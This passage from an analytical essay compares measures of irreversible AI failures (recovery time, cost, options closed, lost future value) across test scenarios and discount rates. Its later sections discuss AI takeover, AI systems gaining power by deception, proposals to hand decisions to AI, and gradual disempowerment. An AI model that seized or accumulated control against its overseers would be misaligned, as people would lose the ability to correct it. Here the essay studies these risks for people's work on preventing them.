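Judged by its results, even a trivial act could count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes which people meet and which children are born, and a century later this leads to a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds it "arguably a little strange" to call the help a catastrophe but sees no harm in it, because it gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers. Refusing to help could just as easily have led to a dictatorship.

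Only the expected loss can guide decisions about which AI failures to prevent. Hindsight is more useful for checking past forecasts.

### Secret lock-in

Expected value also depends on whose probabilities the assessor uses. Greaves tests this with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else has good reason to think the resistance might win. Later, they learn that the dictatorship is permanent.

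Suppose the resistance had a 70% chance of success, based on the evidence available before the discovery, so expected value was 70 out of 100. The discovery lowers expected value to zero. An assessor who updates on the discovery in the usual way, called conditioning, would therefore classify the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the value was lost at the takeover and people have only now found out.

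Greaves's solution, called counterfactual imaging, is to consider what the discovery would cause and ignore what it would reveal. The assessor takes each way the world might be, adds the discovery, and changes only what the discovery would affect. In the 70% of these worlds where the regime was removable, it remains removable, though people there now have misleading evidence that it is permanent. Expected value stays at 70, so the discovery is not a catastrophe unless the news makes the resistance give up.

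The grade of the takeover depends on how the assessor describes it. An assessor who writes "a regime that nobody can ever remove takes over" would grade it as a loss of all future value. If the description is only "a regime takes over" and the evidence gives a 70% chance of overthrow, the expected loss is 30%.

Another solution is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. The objective chance of overthrow fell to about zero at the takeover and did not change when people found out. But it is hard to say which chances this means. If physics is deterministic, the actual future had a probability of 1 all along. Greaves considers using the chances in everyday accounts of politics, as when President Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Greaves sees no obvious way to choose among the many levels of description, however,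 and leans towards probabilities based on evidence.

An assessor who bases the probabilities on evidence has to use the evidence from just before the event. If a lock-in happened in 2010 and everyone knew about it, someone grading it in 2023 with current evidence would find no loss, because the 2023 probabilities would already include the lock-in.

### Potential as expected value

Most definitions still refer to humanity's potential. Greaves argues, by ruling out two other meanings, that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

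Defining potential as the value of the best future still possible fails to capture some losses, because hardly anything is strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom, so potential in this sense might never fall. The definition also fails in a more realistic case, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so potential is undiminished, even though about 99% of expected value has been lost.

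Potential might instead mean the value people could expect if humanity followed the best course of action. This definition would exclude many of the cases that worry people most, since a dictatorship is a catastrophe largely because people can't be relied on to act in the best way. Measures of reachability have the same weakness when they assume everyone makes the best choices.

The remaining option is to weight each possible future by its probability, which gives expected value. This works well for grading failures, but it loses part of the ordinary meaning of "potential", in which a gifted student who never studies still has potential. Convergence Analysis similarly distinguishes destroying humanity's potential from keeping it but never using it well. If humanity was always likely to waste its future, expected value was low to begin with, and a failure that made the waste certain would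 reduce it only a little in absolute terms.

### REGIME

This calculation of the loss in REGIME assumes that life under the police state has no value, that delay itself loses no value, and that humanity faces no risk of extinction after an overthrow. The share of future value that survives is then the chance that overthrow comes before extinction. That chance is again 80%, or 1/(1 + 0.25), because overthrow is four times as likely as extinction in any year. The takeover therefore removes 20% of future value, which is well below either threshold.

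| Yearly chance of overthrow | Chance of recovery | Future value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 71% |
| 0.02% | 7% | 93% |

Cutting the yearly chance of overthrow to one in 1,000 raises the loss to about 71%, which passes the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. The loss reaches 90% only if the yearly chance falls to roughly one in 3,600.

The expected loss stays at 20% as the regime ages. If the regime still stands after 500 years, the chance that it will be overthrown before extinction is still 80%, because the yearly chances haven't changed. The 20% is an average of two possible outcomes, losing nothing and losing everything.

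An overthrow in the original version would raise expected value from 80 to 100. This gain is too small to count as a eucatastrophe under Greaves's definition, which requires a gain comparable to the expected value just before it. If the yearly chance of overthrow were 0.1%, an overthrow would raise expected value from 29 to 100, which would easily qualify.

The first of the three assumptions makes little difference if the future is long. The regime lasts 80 years on average before one event or the other ends it. In a future of a million years, the total is almost the same whether life during those 80 years is worthless or merely poor. This is a serious limitation of the measure, because billions of people could spend their whole lives under a police state with almost no effect on the total. Risk after an overthrow matters more. If the liberated world had only a 90% chance of lasting, 72%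 of future value would remain, a loss of 28%.

### Whether "unrecoverable" adds anything

The forum writer Arepo argues that "unrecoverable" is an unnecessary category. Ord expects any dystopia to end eventually and to leave humanity more likely to collapse or go extinct than to flourish. Arepo replies that nearly all the lost value then comes from humanity dying out on Earth before it can settle space, and that the same is true in Bostrom's scenario where survivors lack easily mined fuel. In Arepo's view, premature extinction already covers both cases. If "unrecoverable" only means that recovery is unlikely, it applies to almost any setback to some degree. In Arepo's proposed model, even the 2008 financial crisis slightly raised the risk of premature extinction.

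REGIME supports part of this, since the whole 20% loss is the chance that extinction comes before overthrow. But if the yearly chances of extinction and overthrow were both zero, the regime would last as long as the universe allowed, and all future value would be lost without humanity dying out early. Arepo accepts this exception but questions whether it is plausible, and adds that a loss of welfare with no effect on humanity's survival shouldn't be called "existential".

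AI may make the exception more plausible. According to *Against Maxipok*, institutions enforced by advanced AI are one way that decisions made this century could last indefinitely. A reader replied that rational agents sometimes act at random, so an AI dictator might eventually end its own lock-in by chance.

Arepo's objection applies more to the label than to the measure. Arepo wants people to compare expected values instead of sorting events into categories, and reporting a loss of 20% or 71% lets them do that. "Unrecoverable" is still a convenient word for a regime with no realistic prospect of ending, as long as the estimate is given with it.

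### Whose values the measure contains

Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that measuring existential risk by lost value ties the subject to one group's values. The dominant approach, which they call techno-utopian, combines the view that more happy lives are always better, hopes for technologically enhanced successors to humanity, and a very high priority for the distant future. They give the example of people living sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Many people would call this a success, but Bostrom's account classes it as an existential catastrophe, along with a nuclear war that kills everyone.

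Ord tries to leave the question of value open by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a "Long Reflection" deciding what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell which risks to reduce until they know what they are protecting. They point to Bostrom's case for extreme surveillance to defend against dangerous technology. Some people would find such surveillance reassuring, while others would regard it as a threat in itself. They also think that neutral wording can hide an author's values, and that a definition is easier to reject when its values are explicit.

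They consider the reply that almost nobody wants certain futures, such as a nuclear winter. They largely accept this about extinction but expect much more disagreement about other futures, so they suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. They also suggest studying how likely catastrophes are separately from how bad they would be.

Greaves is less worried about putting values into the definition. If the definition names only physical events, people with different values can agree on which events qualify but will disagree about how bad they are. If the definition refers to value, they agree that any qualifying event is terrible but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves finds neither kind of definition clearly better.

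Stating the standard of value openly answers the complaint about hidden values, but it doesn't settle who should choose the standard. An assessor can partly address this by reporting the loss under several standards. In the scenario of a billion years without new technology, the loss would be close to 100% for someone who hopes to fill the galaxy with happy people, and zero for someone who wants a fair and stable life on Earth. A decision-maker who sees both figures can tell that the dispute is about values, which more forecasting won't resolve.

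### Estimating the loss

Nobody has reliable figures for any of this. Cremer and Kemp note that economists struggle to forecast output even a year ahead, and they doubt that anyone can tell which catastrophes would permanently change humanity's course. Arepo notes that people disagree about the present risk of premature extinction. On some assumptions, that risk is already high enough for the world to count as unrecoverable.

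*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) discusses how the future's expected value may not be well defined, even if no outcome can be infinitely valuable. The St Petersburg game illustrates the problem. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Every prize is finite, but the expected winnings are infinite because there are infinitely many possible results and each adds $1. If the future offered ever smaller chances of ever larger value in the same way, its expected value would also be infinite, and a failure would not remove any definite fraction of it. An assessor can avoid this by capping the value or length of the future, but the cap then partly determines the answer.

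When expected value is finite, the measure doesn't require an estimate of the future's total value. The loss in REGIME is 20% whether the future contains a trillion lives or a thousand times as many, because the total cancels out. The two yearly chances affect the loss only through their ratio, so it would still be 20% if both were ten times too high.

Errors in opposite directions change the result far more. If the true chance of overthrow were a third of the estimate and the true chance of extinction were three times the estimate, the loss would be 69%. With the errors reversed, it would be under 3%. Errors that large are easy to make about a kind of government that has never existed, so a single percentage would be misleading without a range.

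### The value of a future run by AI

How much value a takeover would destroy also depends on what the AI systems would do with the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of almost no value but keeps humans alive, as people do with giant pandas. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* treats disempowerment by a "valueless superintelligence" as a failure to survive, even if humans don't go extinct. Both conclusions follow from the assumption that the future has little or no value. The dispute is over whether that would be true of a real future run by AI.

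Tom Davidson's 2025 Forethought essay, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, gives reasons to think that some value would survive an AI takeover. Developers reward AI models for being helpful, honest and harmless, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. Even if an AI seized power, the training meant to give it good values might have partly worked, because the failure might lie mainly in the training meant to keep it cooperative. Davidson expects that such systems could waste large parts of the future and still create a great deal of value by human standards.

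He also gives reasons for pessimism. Developers may come to train AI mostly on automated tasks, which reward finishing the job and have little to do with kindness. An AI shaped mainly by such training might fill the future with things people would consider worthless. People also know less about the values of future AI systems than about those of other humans, so the systems that seized power could turn out far worse than the average.

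In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a human, who might be vengeful or sadistic. One reader on the forum LessWrong recalled that earlier discussions there had reached the opposite conclusion. Comparing the two kinds of takeover doesn't show how much value either would destroy relative to a world in which nobody seizes power. For example, an AI takeover that destroyed 95% of the future's value would still be better than a human takeover that destroyed 99%.

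In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand most important decisions to AI. The essay compares three kinds of future. In the best, the world is organised according to the correct values. In the second, it follows a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the third, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge, nobody aims at any particular moral standard. The blogger guesses that each future is worth less than a tenth of the one before, so a human-run future would achieve less than 1% of the possible value.

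These guesses strongly affect the measure. Suppose the best future is worth 100, a human-run future is worth 1, and an AI takeover has a 5% chance of leading to the best future and otherwise leads to nothing of value. The takeover would then raise expected value from 1 to 5, and Greaves's formula would show no loss. If a human-run future were worth 50, the same takeover would lower expected value from 50 to 5, a loss of 90%. The grade therefore depends as much on how well people would use the future as on what the AI would do with it.

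However, the argument for a handover is little reason to worry less about loss of control. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over decisions only if there were strong evidence that the AI systems were not scheming, and if they were good at philosophy, willing to revise their values and already tested on less important decisions. An AI that took power by deception would fail the first condition. Bentham's Bulldog also worries about amoral, profit-maximising AI systems gaining control of most of the world's resources.

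Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone made the same forecast. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes "AI successionists", who are open to digital beings replacing humanity. *Why I am not a successionist* expresses a preference for a future populated by human descendants, even if they spread more slowly and enjoyed less total welfare than AI successors would. *Should The Future Be Human?* raises the possibility that AI systems would not be conscious. If unconscious systems replaced everyone, all future value could be lost, however sophisticated their civilization became.

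Humans might also survive under AI rule with a small share of the universe's resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that advanced AI systems would have no use for people and so no reason to exploit them, and that keeping people alive and well would take very few resources. How much value that preserves depends on whether value grows in proportion to resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. On a common-sense view, this utopia has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future, and it might need only one solar system. But if value grows in proportion to resources, people who kept a billionth of the resources would keep about a billionth of the value, unless the AI systems made good use of the rest. Someone who values self-government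 would consider the loss large in either case.

AI rule would not have to be permanent. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might hand decisions back to people, and therefore recommends keeping human institutions in place during the transition. Suppose an AI-run future would have 30% of the value of a human-run one, and there is a 20% chance of an early return to human control. The expected value is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44% of the baseline, so the loss is 56%, compared with 70% if there were no chance of a return. If the return were possible only because the institutions still existed, keeping them would save 14% of the baseline value.

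## Which failures count as irreversible under each measure

Each measure needs a threshold to determine which failures count as irreversible. For every measure except future value, the threshold is based on a horizon of 50 years, about an adult lifetime. The table scores the five test cases on all four measures, with scores that count as irreversible in bold.

| Case | Recovery time | Cost | Options closed | Future value lost |
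|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Threshold* | Over 50 years | Over $55 trillion | Over half | Over 50% |
| OUTAGE | 11 months | $6.6 trillion | 0 of 5 | Almost none |
| LEAK | **Never** | **No sum is enough** | 1 of 5 | 0.5% |
| PANDEMIC | **115 years** | **$555 trillion** | 1 of 5 | Almost none |
| REGIME | **78 years** | A few billion dollars | **3 of 5** | 20% |
| EXTINCTION | **Never** | **No sum is enough** | **5 of 5** | **100%** |

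In OUTAGE and PANDEMIC, recovery time runs until output is within 1% of its path. In LEAK, it runs until someone has deleted every copy, and in REGIME, until the chance of an overthrow reaches 50%. The cost column includes lost output as well as repairs, because the only remedy in PANDEMIC is to wait for the economy to grow back. The cost threshold is what the world could pay over 50 years by setting aside 1% of its output.

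The options measure uses a list of five futures: output within 1% of its path, the dangerous model held only by its developer, a government that voters can remove, a press free to criticise the government, and a private life without police surveillance. A future counts as closed if people have less than an even chance of reaching it within 50 years. The future value measure covers a million years of steady output, and life under REGIME again counts as worthless.

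### Where the verdicts differ

All four measures class OUTAGE as reversible and EXTINCTION as irreversible. They disagree about the other three cases.

In LEAK, no amount of time or money will bring the copies back, but four of the five futures remain open. An event like PANDEMIC happens about once every thousand years and destroys five years' output, so LEAK removes about 0.5% of future value. Over a million-year future, that small share is a thousand times the loss from a single PANDEMIC. This estimate assumes that humanity survives every outbreak. If one in a hundred killed everyone, LEAK would remove about 90% of the value of that future. If the baseline is the old level of risk, which better defences might restore quickly and cheaply, LEAK could count as reversible on all four measures.

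PANDEMIC is slow to reverse and very expensive. Its lost output is slightly more than the $543.5 trillion price Stix and colleagues put on extinction, so a dollar total can't distinguish a disaster that humanity survives from extinction. PANDEMIC loses almost no future value as long as recovery is certain. If there were a 20% chance that the survivors soon died out, the loss would be 20%, the same as in REGIME. None of the four columns includes the 800 million deaths, which need to be reported separately.

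REGIME does not affect output, and shutting down its data centres would cost little if anyone with the power to do so wanted it. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a forum post, notes that a totalitarian takeover could happen with little bloodshed or economic damage, while a collapse with no recovery would almost by definition involve heavy economic damage. The three political futures are closed because the chance of an overthrow within 50 years is only 37%. Most of the future's value survives because an overthrow will probably come eventually. But the count of closed options depends on how the list is drawn up. If an assessor combined the three political futures into one, only one of three options would be closed, and REGIME would no longer pass that threshold.

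### Whether one measure can replace another

For every pair of measures, the test cases include at least one in which the two do not rise and fall together, so an assessor cannot drop one as a duplicate of the other.

| High on | Low on | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Cost | REGIME |
| Recovery time | Options closed | PANDEMIC |
| Recovery time | Future value lost | LEAK |
| Cost | Future value lost | PANDEMIC |
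| Options closed | Cost | REGIME |
| Options closed | Future value lost | REGIME |

A failure can destroy most expected future value and still score low on the other measures. Suppose that only one kind of future has much value, and that AI advisers gradually talk people out of wanting it, so that the chance of reaching it falls from 80% to 10%. About 88% of expected value is lost, but elections, the press and the economy carry on as before. Nothing needs repair, and people could still choose the valuable future if they wanted it.

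This loss counts only under a measure that includes how people are likely to behave, because the best future is still possible and the best course of action would still lead to it. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that such a measure also requires the assessor to state how well the future was expected to go before the loss.

The four measures agree at the extremes. All are at their maximum if nobody is left to carry out a recovery, and close to zero if people can restore everything quickly and cheaply.

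Between the extremes, the measures agree only under special conditions. Recovery time and cost rise together if each extra year adds the same amount of harm, which is roughly true of two blackouts in the same country but not of a blackout and a war. Options and future value agree if the listed futures can all exist at once, are equally valuable, and together make up everything the assessor values over the same period. Recovery time and future value tend to agree when the horizon is short, because a loss that outlasts the horizon then removes most of the value being counted.

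### Moving the thresholds

This table shows which measures classify each failure as irreversible at three other horizons. The cost threshold is still 1% of output for each year of the horizon, and future value now includes only what happens before the horizon ends.

| Case | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUTAGE | None | None | None |
| LEAK | Time, cost | Time, cost | Time, cost |
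| PANDEMIC | Time, cost | Time, cost | None |
| REGIME | Time, options, value | Value | None |
| EXTINCTION | All four | All four | All four |

The classifications of PANDEMIC and REGIME change. With a horizon of 100 years, PANDEMIC only narrowly counts as irreversible on recovery time, and with a horizon of 120 years it would not. On cost, it would stop counting as irreversible at a horizon of about 500 years.

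REGIME loses about 95% of the value within a ten-year horizon, 65% within 100 years and 21% within 10,000. Greaves considers value thresholds of 50% and 90%, so raising the threshold from the lower to the higher changes only one verdict in the table, the one on REGIME at 100 years. These loss figures depend heavily on the assumption that life under the regime is worthless, which made little difference over a million years. If such a life were worth half as much as a free one, REGIME would lose about 48% within ten years and 37% within 100, and it would not reach either threshold at any of the three horizons.

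Longer horizons make PANDEMIC and REGIME look more reversible, but they make LEAK look less reversible in the version where one outbreak in a hundred kills everyone. The loss in that version is about 5% over 10,000 years and 90% over a million years.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that failure to recover by a given date doesn't establish that a loss is permanent. An assessor who has measured only non-recovery by that date should report only that. To call the loss permanent, they would need to explain why every realistic route to recovery will stay closed. For LEAK, the explanation is that nobody can find all the copies. There is no such explanation for PANDEMIC, so the accurate description is "not recovered within 50 years".

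### Gradual loss

All five test cases begin with an event that someone could date. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a loss of control with no such event, which they called gradual disempowerment. As Jedlička (2026) summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI systems replace people in work and economic decisions, AI-made material reshapes culture, and states come to be run by AI bureaucracies that are effective but leave citizens no real say. No AI has to seize power for this to happen. Firms and governments that hold back from using AI lose ground to those that use it, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

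*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the same process as a build-up of local delegations, many of them rational. If a tax office hands one of its hundred tasks to AI each year, it can take back last year's task within weeks and at little cost by rehiring a few people who did it until recently. That handover closes no important options and has no visible effect on the value of the future, so it looks reversible on all four measures. After 60 years, however, most of the people who knew how to do the work will have retired or died, and there may be nobody left to train replacements.

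An assessor can miss gradual loss partly because of the choice of baseline. Suppose that each year society delegates more to AI and loses 1% of its remaining ability to manage without it. An assessor who compares each year with the one before never finds a loss of more than 1%. Compared with the starting year, however, half of the ability is gone after 69 years and 63% after 100. The assessor therefore needs a fixed baseline to detect gradual loss.

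A fixed baseline shows how much people have handed over, but not whether they could take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how little influence people have now from how likely the loss is to be permanent. People might delegate nearly everything and still be able to reverse it, or they might keep full legal authority over a system they can't switch off because nothing else could keep the hospitals and banks running. A measure of gradual loss therefore has to track the capacity to recover. It should estimate how long people would need to take back everything they had delegated if they decided to do so today, what they would have to give up, and how likely they would be to succeed.

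Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled how that capacity might run down:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In Park and colleagues' model, people gain skill by learning and lose it by forgetting. They learn only from the work they don't delegate to AI, and they learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. Park and colleagues conclude that once skill falls far enough, taking the AI away would not restore it on any practical timescale, whereas simpler models of decay predict that skill would return.

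The model's equation for skill supports a weaker conclusion. If delegation stops completely, going from no skill to 90% takes only about three times as long as going from 50% to 90%, because learning speeds up as skill returns. The model's second equation presents a stronger obstacle to recovery. People delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are, so a population that had lost its skills but still had access to AI would soon start delegating again.

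The evidence so far covers the loss of skill better than its return. Park and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After 12 weeks of working with AI, they detected precancerous growths without AI at a rate 21% lower than before. Park and colleagues also fitted their model to two decades of school test scores from 15 countries, but the average score fell only gently, so the data can't show whether there is a point of collapse.

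Recovery could also remain possible but become too expensive for anyone to choose. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding human expertise would need such large and sustained investment that institutions would rationally keep using AI instead. If so, the estimated cost of taking everything back from AI might give an earlier warning than the other measures, because it could rise every year while output stayed high and elections still took place.

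Gradual loss of capacity matters even if it never becomes a catastrophe by itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society until one critical event triggers a disaster. OUTAGE takes a year to repair when engineers can still run a power grid without AI. If the same attack happened 60 years later, after those engineers had retired without successors, nobody might be able to repair the damage.

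### Whether slow change leaves time to correct it

The usual reply is that people will notice and push back. Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People who lose work or autonomy form movements. Jedlička's examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike over AI. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of control less likely. If one country kept its human expertise, others could learn from it.

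This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that correction would come in time. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they would lose much of their force once AI could do the same work. People may therefore become less able to resist as they lose influence, in which case the early decades matter much more than the later ones.

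Gradual disempowerment may not leave many decades for correction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" is relative to scenarios of sudden takeover. People also have to notice the problem before they can correct it, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control might go undetected until people have already given up their authority. Reforms meant to help could also hide the loss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions could make institutions look accountable and so help them delegate even more.

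Sienicki and Sienicki take a middle position. Institutions can adapt, as shown by the better safety rules that aviation, medicine and nuclear power developed, but they can still fall behind if the systems they oversee improve faster. Whether slow change leaves enough time depends on how fast each improves and on whether people keep practising the skills they would need. In simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI left them with 92% more skill than without the rule.

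### One cut-off or four scores

A single cut-off makes rules clear and decisions fast. A developer can follow an instruction such as "get approval for anything you couldn't undo within a day" without weighing four estimates. Some decisions also have to be yes or no. A system that checks an AI agent's commands before they run must either allow a deletion or block it, and it may have less than a second to do so.

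A cut-off can exaggerate the difference between cases on either side of it. With a limit of 100 years on median recovery time, PANDEMIC (115 years) counts as irreversible and REGIME (78 years) doesn't, even though REGIME has a one in five chance of ending in extinction and PANDEMIC's recovery is certain.

Anyone who wants a single cut-off also has to decide how to combine the four measures. At the original 50-year thresholds, every failure except OUTAGE counts as irreversible if passing any one threshold is enough, but only EXTINCTION counts if a failure must pass all four. The choice between these rules matters more here than most changes to the thresholds.

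A profile of four scores avoids that choice and keeps the information in each. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki favour separate measures for judging whether people and AI systems can safely coexist, because economic benefit, oversight and recovery capacity can move in different directions. But a profile doesn't settle what an official should do, and people who want a particular answer can quote whichever score supports it.

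A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 sorts AI harms into three classes, with a response for each. Product-safety regulators would deal with repairable harms. Locally irreversible harms would fall under strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it wasn't careless. Systemically irreversible harms would call for precautionary limits on design. A harm counts as systemically irreversible only if nobody can restore what it damaged to working order, it changes trust or the standing of institutions across many decisions, and it spreads faster than any central authority can correct it.

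The scheme is practical because it links each class to a response, but requiring a failure to meet all three conditions gives strange results. LEAK spreads beyond recall and nobody can reverse it, but it might not damage trust in institutions. In that case it would count as locally irreversible, even with copies all over the world, and the main remedy would be a lawsuit against the developer after a pandemic. The proposal also assigns harms from automation that works as intended, such as mass job losses, to economic policy. Much of gradual disempowerment would fall into that group, so governments would respond with retraining and income support even if the loss of human control was becoming permanent.

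It seems better to keep the four scores for assessment and set a separate cut-off for each decision. A hospital choosing an AI system might limit recovery time, because patients can't wait long for treatment. A parliament deciding whether AI should run part of the government has more reason to limit the options this could close off, and to check every few years that people could still do the work themselves.

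## How the choice of measure changes estimates of expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of PANDEMIC and a 0.1% chance of EXTINCTION are equally bad on the first day, since each means 8 million expected deaths and an expected fall in world output of 0.1%. They differ afterwards, because output recovers from PANDEMIC but not from EXTINCTION. An assessor who looked only at the first day would pay the same to prevent either, but one who added up lost output over a million years would pay about 20,000 times as much to prevent EXTINCTION.

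### What permanence adds to a loss

Suppose a failure lowers output by a share D, and the gap then closes at a yearly rate r, so that after t years it is D·e⁻ʳᵗ. The assessor also applies a yearly discount rate d, so a loss t years from now counts for only e⁻ᵈᵗ as much as the same loss today. Adding up the discounted losses over all future years gives

loss = ∫ D e⁻ʳᵗ e⁻ᵈᵗ dt = D / (d + r)

If the gap never closes, r is zero and the loss is D/d. This is (d + r)/d times the loss from a gap that closes at a positive rate r. The table shows these losses for a 10% fall in output, measured in years of world output.

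| Discount rate | Gap closes at 2% a year | Gap never closes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 | 100 | 21 |
| 0.01% | 5.0 | 1,000 | 201 |

The second column shows the loss in PANDEMIC. As the discount rate falls, this loss stays between two and five years' output, because most of the damage comes in the first century or so and still counts even at a fairly high rate. The permanent loss grows three-hundredfold, and at a rate of 0.01%, about 90% of it comes more than a thousand years from now.

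The last column also compares the two risks at the start of this section. With a 3% discount rate, a 0.1% chance of EXTINCTION is 1.7 times as bad as a 1% chance of PANDEMIC; with a 0.01% rate, it is 201 times as bad. Two officials who agree on every fact about both failures but use these different discount rates could disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about how to divide a budget between them.

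These rates apply to losses measured as a share of output. An economist who discounts money at 5% a year and expects output to grow by 2% a year would use the difference, 3%.

At low discount rates, small permanent losses matter more than large temporary ones. Suppose that 95% of the gap in PANDEMIC closes at 2% a year but the other 5%, which is 0.5% of output, never does. The permanent part makes up about 8% of the total loss at a discount rate of 3%, but more than 90% at 0.01%. At the lower rate, an assessor who stopped counting once output was within 1% of its path would miss nearly all of the permanent loss.

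The arithmetic is the same if the whole gap has a 95% chance of closing and a 5% chance of lasting forever. At a discount rate of 0.01%, that 5% chance makes the expected loss eleven times what it would be if recovery were certain. Research into whether recovery could fail is then worth more than research into how fast it would happen.

### Impatience or later disasters

Part of the discount rate can reflect impatience, which means giving less weight to a harm just because it comes later. Someone who thinks a death in 2300 is as bad as a death today would set this part to zero.

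The discount rate can also stand for the yearly chance that a later event erases the difference the failure made. If a flood destroys a town in 2050, it no longer matters whether the town rebuilt its library after a fire in 2040. With a constant yearly chance d of such an event, the probability that the difference still exists after t years is e⁻ᵈᵗ, the same factor as before. This part of the rate is a forecast, so an assessor can't set it to zero on ethical grounds. Someone who is impatient and also expects later disasters would add the two parts.

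Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) uses the second meaning to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. The paper compares two ways of spending $1 million. On public health in poor countries, it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. On preventing extinction, it would raise the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. To get this deliberately low figure, Tarsney assumed that all of humanity's work over those thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point, then calculated what share of that work $1 million would pay for.

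The value of the second grant depends on how long its effect would last after those thousand years. The effect would end if humanity later went extinct, or if a replacement appeared, such as another intelligent species evolving on Earth, because a civilization would then exist whether or not humanity had survived. Tarsney combines the yearly chances of both kinds of event in a single rate, and thinks it safe to assume that this rate is at most one in a million a year. In the terms used here, it is d + r, where d is the rate of later disasters and r is the rate of replacements. Because replacements are possible, even EXTINCTION has a recovery rate if the assessor cares whether a civilization exists but not whether it is human.

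The table gives the value of the extinction grant as a multiple of the public health grant.

| Combined yearly rate | People settle space | People stay in the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

In the last column, the value is close to the yearly benefit divided by the combined rate, as in the formula D/(d + r), until the ageing Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. In the middle column, the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so a tenfold cut in the rate can raise the value about ten-thousandfold. The extinction grant is better if the rate is below 0.000135 a year with space settlement, or below 0.000000012 without it.

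The second threshold depends heavily on Tarsney's cautious inputs, which make it look almost impossible to meet. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in the chance of survival, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as today, the extinction grant would have the higher expected value at any rate below about 0.006 a year.

### Uncertainty about the rate

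Nobody knows the long-run rate of disasters, d, and averaging the loss over its possible values gives a very different answer from calculating the loss at a single middling value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that d is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 0.001%. At the average rate of about 0.9%, a permanent 10% fall in output adds up to a loss of about 11 years' output. But the probability-weighted average of the losses at the two rates is about 1,009 years' output, nearly all of it from the less likely rate.

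Tarsney reaches a similar result. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle space and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the combined rate is no more than one in a million a year. These two chances alone make the extinction grant worth at least 47 times the public health grant. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives this challenge, but worries that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Some people think expected value is a poor guide in such cases, and there is no agreed way to modify it.

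A fixed rate also implies that long-term survival is extremely unlikely, even when the yearly risk is small. In the forum thread *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, one reader of a cost-effectiveness model pointed out that a constant 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of extinction leaves a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years. An assessor who considers a million-year future merely unlikely doesn't really believe in that constant rate.

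*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows that a risk forecast affects estimates of both the probability of a catastrophe and the value of preventing it. In the paper's simple model, the expected future is worth only four centuries like the present one if every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, and nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%. Halving the risk for one century adds half a century's value whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a higher risk also means there is less future to save.

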